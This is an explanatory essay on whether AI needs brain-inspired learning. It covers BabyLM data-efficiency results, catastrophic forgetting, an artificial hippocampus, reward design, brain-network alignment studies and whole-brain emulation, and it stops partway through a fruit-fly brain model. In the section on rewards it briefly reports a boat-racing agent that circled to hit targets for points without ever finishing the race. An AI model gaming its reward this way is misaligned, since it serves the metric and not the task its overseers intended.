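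Developers train all the leading LLMs with backpropagation. Hinton suggested in 2023 that it may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does, since LLMs store far more facts than a person in far fewer connections. Overmann takes the opposite view and proposes a network that learns by switching individual connections on, but its applications so far are small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

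### Words heard and words read

Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, so by age 12 they have heard up to about 84 million. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 300,000 times as many.

This ratio overstates the difference, because Qwen3 also learned programming, a great deal of science and more than a hundred languages and dialects. Children also learn from more than words, and Yann LeCun has pointed out how much they see. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about a byte per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as 36 trillion tokens of text. But children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

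A fairer comparison gives a model as many words as a child hears. Since 2023 the BabyLM contest has asked researchers to train models on up to 100 million words, which *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) describes as "human-sized amounts of data". A smaller track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition, so a Strict-Small model can go through its data at most ten times.

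*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Strict-Small results as of 8 September 2026. The table shows the range of scores among ten leading entries on three of the nine measures.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 67–73% | 50% |
| Entity Tracking | Work out where things are after several moves | 17–29% | About 20% |
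| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

These models have learned a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard for models trained on the full 100 million words had reached 80.75% by early May. Individual people scored about 89% when the test was made. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first contest that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

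Models trained at this scale also lack large LLMs' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, had hoped to test their models this way, but found that the models had seen too little data for it to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

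### Closing the data gap

The most obvious remedy is to make models learn more as children do. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that taking some inspiration from how people learn language can help. The most popular approach is a curriculum that starts with easy material. But in 2025, as in the two previous years, Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or the training procedure worked better. Models in the tracks that added pictures or feedback from a teacher, which children also get, generally scored lower than models trained on text alone. These were crude versions of a child's experience, so the results don't rule out that better versions would help.

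The successful methods mostly change what the network has to predict. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and that it changed which words were hidden as training went on. Yang and colleagues' leading entry in 2026 used a related idea. Suppose a text says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box. A model can often guess a word missing later in the text from its neighbours, so training does little to teach it to track the key. Hiding more of the nearby clues forces the model to use the earlier sentence.

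Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, designed and ran the experiments behind that entry. The entry scored 42.25 overall, slightly above the 41.80 of the best entry from anyone else. Though the gain was small, it suggests that AI systems can themselves search for more efficient ways to learn.

Developers can also get more from the same text by using more computation. In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues trained several models separately on 200 million tokens, repeating the text many times and penalising large weights much more strongly than usual, then averaged the models' predictions. They estimated that this could match their standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. That would be useful as new text becomes scarce, but it would close only a small part of the data gap between language models and people, which may be as large as 300,000-fold.

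### Does evolution count as pre-training?

A common reply is that evolution has already trained a child's brain, while an LLM starts with random weights.

The size of the human genome limits this reply. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so each takes 2 bits to store, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Storing one byte per synapse takes at least 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much. So evolution can't have passed down a trained network synapse by synapse. A child can't inherit the vocabulary of English either, because it is far too recent.

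But 775 megabytes could hold as many one-byte weights as the second-largest version of GPT-2 (2019) has, although the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Anthony Zador and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could compress the weights of several trained networks by several orders of magnitude and recover networks that performed nearly as well without further training. A genome could use similar compression to pass on useful circuits. Newborn foals, which can stand within about an hour, must inherit some circuits of this kind.

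For language and abstract thought, evolution seems more like the researcher who designs a learning system than the text that trains it. The roughly 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA would fit in about 40 megabytes. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, so a compact set of changes seems to have greatly changed what a brain can learn.

If so, the data gap remains even after accounting for evolution. This suggests that a much more efficient learner has a short description, and that engineers might find one too. They have begun to automate the search for learning rules. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published a rule for reinforcement learning that a computer had discovered from the experience of many simulated agents. The rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

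### Learning on the job

Developers normally stop changing an LLM's weights when they release it, so it has to be told about a customer's odd requirements again, while an employee who has been told once will remember them next month. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), Doug Burger, who leads research there, recalls the example of a basement staircase with one uneven step. After someone repairs the step, the owner stumbles the first time, wobbles the second and has adapted by the fourth. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that studies the brain to improve AI, adds that people can make such updates without disturbing everything else they know.

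Artificial networks often forget an old task when they are trained on a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.5, and has learned task A, in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 1. It is then trained only on task B, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should also give 1. Because the second input is zero, only the first weight changes. It rises to 1, and the unit now gives 1.5 on task A. Weights of 1 and 0 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would reach them, but training on B alone never changes the second weight. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after their network learned to add one to small numbers and then forgot how while learning to add two.

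The brain seems to avoid this by having a fast learning system and a slow one. In a theory that James McClelland and colleagues published in 1995, the hippocampus stores each new event quickly, then replays it so that the cortex can learn it gradually alongside older memories. Experiments have since shown that the hippocampus can learn quickly. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found that a single long voltage surge in a mouse's hippocampal cell can make the cell respond to a particular place from then on. The surge strengthened inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it.

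Engineers also mix old examples with new ones, which works well if they still have the old data and can afford the training. Another solution is to change fewer weights. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, of which each input used only a few. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on older questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights on the new facts. The method resembles the sparse activity of the hippocampus, but it still uses simple units.

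Most products avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The harness can save notes to a file, feed in a long history, or search a database and paste in relevant passages, which is called retrieval. It can also preserve the model's earlier reasoning between steps, which affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Several models can now take in a million tokens at once, but an employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day handles about five million words, or nearly seven million tokens, in a working year. A model doing a year of such work would have to rely on notes and retrieval, and would do well only if it saved the right things and found them again. Notes also work better for facts than for skills such as playing the violin.

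### The case for an artificial hippocampus

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that AGI needs an explicit memory like the one the hippocampus supports. Explicit memory covers facts and events that people can deliberately recall. Implicit memory covers habits and skills, such as riding a bicycle. Park's argument has three steps:

1. LLMs learn as implicit memory does. They need many repetitions, spread what they learn across the network and change in response to errors. The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure, in a small set of cells, without an error to correct.
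2. In people, planning, logical reasoning and awareness of what one knows depend heavily on explicit memory.
3. So LLMs can't fully acquire these abilities by implicit learning alone.

Park sets out eight requirements for an artificial version. It should represent each item with a few active units, keep similar items apart, link related ones, store each item after a single exposure, and recover a whole memory from part of it. Its contents should also change over time, mainly without error-driven training, and old links should fade as new ones form.

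Recovering a whole memory from part of it can be simple. Suppose an event activates units 2, 5 and 9, and the system sets every link among them, including each unit's link to itself, to 1. Later, a cue activates only units 2 and 5. Units 2, 5 and 9 each receive a total of 2 through the links, and the other units receive nothing. If the three units with the most input become active, the system has recovered the whole memory, including unit 9.

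The second step is the weakest, because it describes how people reason, and a machine might reason in another way. Even the evidence from people is mixed. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged early in life. They could barely remember daily events, yet they had attended ordinary schools and had low-average to average language, literacy and factual knowledge. The damage didn't prevent them from learning facts or thinking, but they couldn't safely be left alone, which greatly limited how independently they could live. This supports a narrower version of Park's claim, about work that depends on remembering what happened.

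Transformers already have something like explicit memory. They can use a fact immediately after it appears once in the input, and attention can retrieve it from a related cue without any change to the weights. Park classes the input window as working memory, and the window does lose its contents when the session ends. The missing part is therefore permanent storage, which notes and retrieval partly provide. Park's example of a task too large for the window is a 1,000-page book, but at about 400,000 tokens it now fits in a million-token window.

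Park also wrote that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible". LLMs have since solved open problems in mathematics. Park generally explains such successes by saying that machines can read far more than any person and can use backpropagation, so they can take implicit learning well beyond its human limits. That may be right, but it weakens the case that explicit memory is essential, because it sets no clear limit on what implicit learning can do.

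Park proposes a sharper test, in which developers would train a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, leave out all multiplication exercises, and see whether it can multiply. For tests that involve tracking a changing situation, Park would not let the model write down the state as it goes. This restriction makes sense for finding out how a model thinks, but it is too strict for judging usefulness, because people also do long multiplication on paper.

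Even if Park is right, the remedy doesn't require a detailed model of the brain. Park says a full biological replica is unnecessary, and ordinary artificial units could meet the requirements.

### Drives and rewards

People learn from what happens to them, and they also have built-in reasons to care about it, such as hunger, curiosity and a wish for company. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Juan Alvaro Gallego says that crows and mice have goals of their own, while computers have none.

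Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone think these drives may account for much of what evolution contributed to intelligence. In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued that the brain trains different regions on different goals, and that these goals change as a child develops. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers it, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part supplies rewards, and its rules are largely innate.

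This raises a puzzle, because a genome can't specify in advance which cortical cells will come to represent a friend or a spider. Byrnes proposes that the steering part has crude senses of its own. It might react to anything small that scuttles, for example, and make the body flinch. The cortex learns to predict the flinch, and soon the word "spider" is enough to cause unease. A simple innate rule can thus attach feelings to ideas that played no part in its evolution. Atlases of brain cells published in 2023 fit this account, because they show many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. But the extra types could also serve breathing, sleep and other bodily functions.

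Engineers have found it hard to write good rewards by hand. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets and crashing into things. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

One alternative is to learn the reward from people. A person compares two attempts, and a second network learns to give each attempt a score *r* such that

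probability that the person prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*B − *r*A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would have been very difficult to specify by hand. Developers now use the same method to make LLMs more helpful.

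A much simpler reward works well when a computer can check the answer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers, with a smaller rule about format, and without building in curiosity or a desire to understand. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and it learned to write longer reasoning and check its own work.

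No comparable result exists for an evolved reward function, because nobody has yet worked one out in enough detail to copy. Such a function might matter most where feedback is slow or hard to define, as in raising a child, leading a team or choosing which scientific question to pursue. An LLM can get some of the judgement these tasks require from human writing, which reflects human drives, and its goals from its user. Lacking drives of its own is therefore a smaller obstacle to useful work than having a poor memory, though it may make an AI less able to direct itself for months at a time.

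### Did the biology come first?

Advocates of neuroscience often support their case with past successes. In the three best-known examples, biology didn't always lead.

| Method | Main work in biology or psychology | Main work in AI | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Hubel and Wiesel on vision in cats, 1959–62 | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980; LeCun's trained version, 1989 | Biology |
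| Temporal-difference learning | Conditioning theory, 1972; dopamine recordings, 1990s | Sutton and Barto, 1980s | Psychology, then AI, then the brain recordings |
| Experience replay | Hints in sleeping rats, 1989; clear evidence, 1994 | Long-Ji Lin, 1992 | Neither clearly |

Convolution is the clearest case of an idea borrowed from the brain. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond to an edge at one spot, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell. Engineers then made every position in the image use exactly the same weights, which real neurons have no known way to do.

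Temporal-difference learning trains a system to predict future reward. Its error is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* the predicted future reward and *γ* a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and *γ* is 1. At first the juice is unexpected, so *δ* is 1 when it arrives. After training, the light predicts it, so *δ* is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, *δ* is −1.

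Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired at the juice at first, later fired at the light instead, and paused when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this with the equation that Richard Sutton had already developed for machines. Sutton and Andrew Barto had started from theories of animal learning, and their work in AI now helped neuroscientists understand dopamine. AI research helped again in 2020, when DeepMind and Harvard researchers found signs in mice of a newer AI method that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average.

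With replay, a program stores past experiences and trains on them again in a mixed order. Lin used it in 1992 to help simulated robots learn from less experience. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that were active together during a task were active together again during sleep. DeepMind later drew on both lines of work for a program that learned Atari games. Without replay, its score on Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

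Studying brains and behaviour has led to useful methods, and engineers have also reached similar ideas on their own. In each case a general principle was enough, and the engineers ignored nearly all the detail of real cells.

### A bet on data efficiency

Investors are now funding another attempt to train AI with far less data. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025, had raised $180 million by February 2026, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026).

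In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains why the investment firm Sequoia backed the AI lab. He thinks data now limits progress more than computing power does. He describes a debate between people who want to scale up today's LLMs and people who think AGI is two or three research breakthroughs away and would therefore fund projects that may take five to ten years. The lab believes scale alone is not enough, and plans to try various ways of building models "inspired by the data efficiency of biology". Cahn says its name alludes to a more biological idea of machine intelligence, but nothing in the plan requires simulating a brain.

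*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the lab raised another $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, while it still had no product on sale. Asher Spector said that demand for AI would outgrow the supply of both chips and data, and that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. To get more performance, the lab has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, which is conventional engineering. The valuation reflects how much investors think a more efficient learner would be worth. To show that it has found one, the lab would need to build a model that matches an ordinary LLM's abilities after training on a small fraction of the text.

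## Whether trained networks come to resemble the brain

Brains and artificial networks almost certainly learn by different rules, but they could still develop similar internal activity. Neuroscientists test for this by trying to predict recordings of a brain from the activity of a network. If a network trained only to do a task resembles the part of the brain that does the same task, the biological detail missing from its units may not matter much for that task.

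### How the test works

The usual test, called an encoding model, has five steps:

1. Record brain activity while a person or animal sees or hears a set of pictures, sounds or sentences.
2. Run the same material through a trained network and save the activity of the units in one layer.
3. For each recording site, find the weighted sum of those units that best predicts the recordings. This step uses only part of the data and leaves the network's own weights alone.
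4. Use that sum to predict the site's responses to the rest of the material, and correlate the predictions with what the brain did.
5. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest value that any model could reach.

The prediction in step 3 is

predicted response = *c*₀ + *c*₁*h*₁ + *c*₂*h*₂ + …

where each *h* is the activity of one unit and the *c*s are the fitted weights.

The ceiling is needed because a brain never responds to the same sound in exactly the same way twice. Suppose a site's responses to two playings of the same sounds correlate at 0.64. Both responses contain noise but a model's prediction does not, so the model's ceiling is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. A model with a raw correlation of 0.6 then scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Some studies report the square of this score, which is the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, here about 56%.

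### From vision to language

Yamins, Hong and colleagues produced the founding result for vision in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They showed monkeys 5,760 images of objects against cluttered backgrounds and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They also generated thousands of convolutional networks. The networks that sorted the objects into categories more accurately tended to predict the recordings better. Among networks that a search had optimised for sorting, the correlation between the two measures was 0.78.

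The team then built a larger network that matched human accuracy. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted activity in V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. A hypothetical model given every object's category but no other information did worse, so correct categorization alone doesn't explain the match.

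*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people who read or listened to English. The best model, GPT-2 XL from 2019, scored close to 100% of the ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better (*r* = 0.44), but scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The team concluded that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

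A score of 100% meant only that a model had reached the ceiling, which was 0.32, 0.17 or 0.20 depending on the set of recordings. Even on the most reliable set, a model at the ceiling had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual recordings and explained about 10% of their variance.

### Spikes in the auditory cortex

A brain scan averages the activity of many neurons over a second or more. Predicting how many spikes a few neurons produce in a small fraction of a second is a harder test than predicting a scan, because artificial units discard the timing of spikes.

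In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) played 499 English sentences and 303 monkey calls to three squirrel monkeys. They recorded on 1,718 channels, each typically picking up one to five neurons, and analysed those that responded reliably (404 for speech and 489 for calls). They then used the activity of each layer of six speech-recognition networks to predict the number of spikes in every 50-millisecond window.

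For sentences, the best layers reached a median correlation of about 0.6 after correction for noise, comparable to the best models that other researchers had fitted directly to auditory neurons. (The introduction gives a figure above 0.7 without specifying the kind of sound.) The networks predicted responses to monkey calls even better, although they had been trained on human speech. They could also predict changes in spike counts from one 20-millisecond window to the next.

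But the networks that recognised speech best did not predict the neurons' responses best. The best predictor was a layer that processes each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could use sounds the monkey hadn't heard yet. A layer can therefore match the results of the brain's processing without computing them the same way. Auditory neurons also carry information in the timing of their spikes, almost to the millisecond, which is finer than these networks can represent.

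### Why this supports simple units

Researchers used brain data only after training these networks. If the networks' units were too crude to form the features that a brain extracts from pictures and sounds, a weighted sum of the units' outputs should have predicted the activity of neurons poorly. A good deal of what the brain computes in the early stages of hearing and in recognising objects therefore seems not to depend on the details of its cells.

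The contravariance principle also gives a theoretical reason to expect a match. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that can do very hard tasks should come to resemble each other. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network that learned only to predict its next visual input. Its units developed responses like those in several areas of the visual cortex, including sensitivity to the overall direction of motion. The network also matched recordings from mice more closely than the alternative models.

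### Does the match keep rising?

If the contravariance principle is right, the match between networks and the brain should keep improving as models become more capable. Citing a 2025 article by Drew Linsley and colleagues, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that the match in vision improved for years and then stopped improving. They suggest that the latest vision models are getting better by finding solutions unlike the brain's.

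*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The models' match with the brain's language network rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and then levelled off. Their grasp of grammar followed a similar course, but their world knowledge and reasoning went on improving. Models that had become better than people at predicting words became worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word.

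One explanation is that the language network mainly handles the structure of language, so a model's later abilities might match other parts of the brain. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) provides some support. In the default mode network, a group of regions involved in spontaneous thought, the match rose with the models' size (*r* = 0.55) and with their scores on a creativity test (*r* = 0.52). Both correlations weakened when the researchers used the models' activity from after they had answered.

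Studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 LLMs with the brain responses of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers tended to match the brain's earlier responses to a word, and later layers its later ones. In a set of models that differed only in size, this ordering became clearer as the models grew (*r* = 0.87 with the logarithm of size). But AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict how well a model matched the brain once they took the same number of units from every model. A larger model has more units to include in the fitted sum, which can raise the score by itself. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study in which correcting for this shrank or reversed the advantage of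 larger models.

All these results come from models whose internal activity researchers can read. That excludes GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the most capable systems match the brain more or less closely than earlier models do.

### How unlike models get the same score

Suppose one network has a unit for an object's width and a unit for its height, while a second network has a unit for width plus height and a unit for width minus height. No unit in one network behaves like any unit in the other, but weighted sums can turn either pair into the other. If brain activity is predicted from weighted sums of units, both networks would therefore predict it equally well. Researchers allow this flexibility partly because the next layer of a network can also undo such mixing. With thousands of units, though, it lets very different models reach the same score.

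Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 short videos. The top models included one trained to fill in missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to work out three-dimensional shape. Using a weighted sum of unit activities fitted to the scans, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

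The team then added a stricter requirement. A layer that resembles V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should predict V1 well and the later areas less well, in the same proportions as another person's V1 does. Every model fell short. The video model and its relatives, which had the highest overall scores on the usual test, did badly for most brain regions.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found a similar problem in a simulation. They used one of 20 vision models to generate artificial judgements about which object is the odd one out, then checked which of the 20 fitted those judgements best. Even with millions of judgements, the method picked the correct model less than 80% of the time. They studied behaviour rather than brain recordings, but they fitted the same kind of sums.

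### Simple features and untrained networks

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) also challenge the 2021 language result directly in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They point out that Schrimpf and colleagues split their data at random, so sentences from the same passage could fall on both sides of the split. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring recordings are similar whatever the words are. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language, only which items were close together in time. With random splits, it did as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

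When they held out whole passages instead, the model without language scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed well above zero. They then checked how much of GPT-2 XL's success simple features could explain, including the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words in each recording interval. For the passages, they added GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears.

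| Recordings | GPT-2 XL's score in 2021, as a share of the ceiling | Share of its explained variance that simple features account for |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of people reading passages | Close to 100% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes on the brains of people reading sentences | Close to 100% | Over 80% |
| Scans of people listening to stories | 32% | Nearly 100% |

Hadidi and colleagues also found that the link between predicting words and matching the brain disappeared once they left out models like GloVe, which ignore context. They limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings and note that studies with longer stories often find the link.

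Untrained networks pose a related problem. Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL scored about 51% on average with random weights, and suggested that the transformer's design might itself be brain-like. With stricter splits, AlKhamissi and colleagues still found that untrained models scored about half as much as trained ones. But Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word count alone could explain more than 98% of untrained GPT-2 XL's success. A random network preserves much of its input, and the fitted sum can pick out whatever is useful.

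Some of the match survives such checks. In Raugel and colleagues' study, untrained models predicted brain activity very poorly. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlation remains after reducing the number of dimensions and is specific to models trained on human language. Training on language therefore seems to produce some real resemblance to the brain, but much less than the headline scores of 2021 suggested.

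### The dispute over grid cells

Another test of resemblance is whether a network develops a particular kind of cell found in the brain. Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues described grid cells in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. These cells are thought to help an animal work out where it is from its own movements, an ability called path integration. In 2018 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, trained networks on path integration and found units with grid-like patterns. This looked like strong evidence that the task alone leads to the brain's solution.

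In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned path integration, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. The networks represent position through output units, each trained to be most active at one place. Much depended on the target activity the researchers chose for these units. Grids rarely formed when the target was a simple bump of activity around that place, but formed much more readily when the bump had a ring of reduced activity around it.

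Ben Sorscher and colleagues had explained why in 2019. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves of different lengths. A simple bump is made mostly of very long waves, while a bump with a ring around it is strongest at one wavelength. Training favours that wavelength, and if the units' activity can't be negative, it also favours a sum of three such waves at 60 degrees to each other, which forms a triangular lattice.

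Sorscher's team replied to the 2022 study that their theory had predicted which settings would fail. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that little about real neurons justifies choosing the settings that succeed, so the modellers had in effect built in the result. On either view, path integration alone doesn't guarantee grid cells. Most of the networks that learned the task did so without grid cells, which suggests that a network can perform a function well without the brain's best-known solution.

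### Resemblance and usefulness

A close match between a network and brain recordings is evidence that simple units can do what one part of the brain does. It can't show that they can do everything a useful person does, because the recordings cover a few seconds or minutes of looking, listening or reading, and nobody has run this test on someone learning a job over a year.

We can conclude even less from a poor match. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models deliberately trained to match the brain less well. In one case the match fell significantly for six participants, with no significant change in how well the model predicted words. But the altered models did worse on other linguistic tasks. The match may reflect something useful, or the extra training may have damaged both the match and performance on those tasks.

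A mismatch between a model and the brain can still suggest where to look for the model's weaknesses. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT-2 XL's failures to predict brain responses mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on those subjects improved the match. But developers can test for such weaknesses more directly by giving a model social and physical problems.

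A system could do a person's work equally well even if its internal activity did not predict the activity of any neuron in the brain. Resemblance matters much more to researchers who build a model from a connectome, because they are trying to reproduce a particular nervous system.

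## What attempts to emulate whole brains have shown

An emulation has to work internally the way one particular brain does, so its builders must measure that brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom divided emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model, and running the model on a computer. They estimated that a model of a human brain with simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, faster than any computer at the time. Supercomputers have reached that speed since 2022, but nobody has the measurements needed to build such a model.

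Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They describe three tasks: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model, ideally one connected to a body.

### Recording, mapping and running

Recordings show how cells behave, which a wiring diagram alone does not, and give modellers data to check a model against. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. At that scale it takes only about two pictures a second, so it misses individual spikes.

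The best recordings now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the recording speed. Still, nobody has recorded a whole brain (more than 90% of its neurons at once) at single-spike resolution in any animal. In larger animals, this is partly because brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can separate individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain.

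To map a brain's structure, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The project took about 15 years, and the team traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, thanks to faster microscopes and to AI that does most of the tracing. People still correct the AI's mistakes, and doing so took 33 person-years for one fly's brain.

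The table shows where the three tasks stood in late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recording | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About half the neurons | Complete | Part of the nervous system steers a simulated body |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Photographed, with corrections under way | Single circuits, and forecasts of brain activity |
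| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million neurons | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 neurons from one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain | Tests approaching full scale, without measured wiring |

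For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive programme to cost between $100 million and roughly $1 billion. At $100 per neuron, the map alone would cost $7 billion, so the price would have to fall to $14 per neuron or less to fit a budget of $1 billion. Photographing the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the advanced microscopes that current projects use, and the pictures would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Running the model would be easier. It would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single AI chip can perform, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds.

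A human brain has well over 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's. Photographing it in five years by the same method would take roughly 100,000 microscopes, and the pictures would fill more than two zettabytes. At $100 per neuron, the map would cost $8.6 trillion. Recording neurons' activity is even further behind. Electrode arrays implanted in patients can work for years, but they often pick up well under 150 separate neurons. Newer probes have followed about 100 neurons from a single insertion, but only during surgery and typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

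### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm C. elegans shows that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had its map for 40 years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each divided into many small compartments with 14 types of ion channel. Its builders adjusted the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. When attached to a simulated body, the model moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical source, but it doesn't do much else.

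Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells in its head. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. These chemicals include more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that models them.

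Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead trained an ordinary artificial network to predict the recordings, without modelling the biology. Using data from 284 worms, they could forecast activity about 20 steps ahead, or some 15 to 20 seconds. To reach 180 steps by the same method, they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

The fruit fly has been more encouraging. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that their wiring determines more of what they do than wiring does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more.

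Philip Shiu and colleagues used this in 2024 to build a remarkably simple model of an adult fly's brain. It has about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same threshold, time constant and other settings. The strength of each connection is

weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i* = (sign of *j*) × (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × *W*

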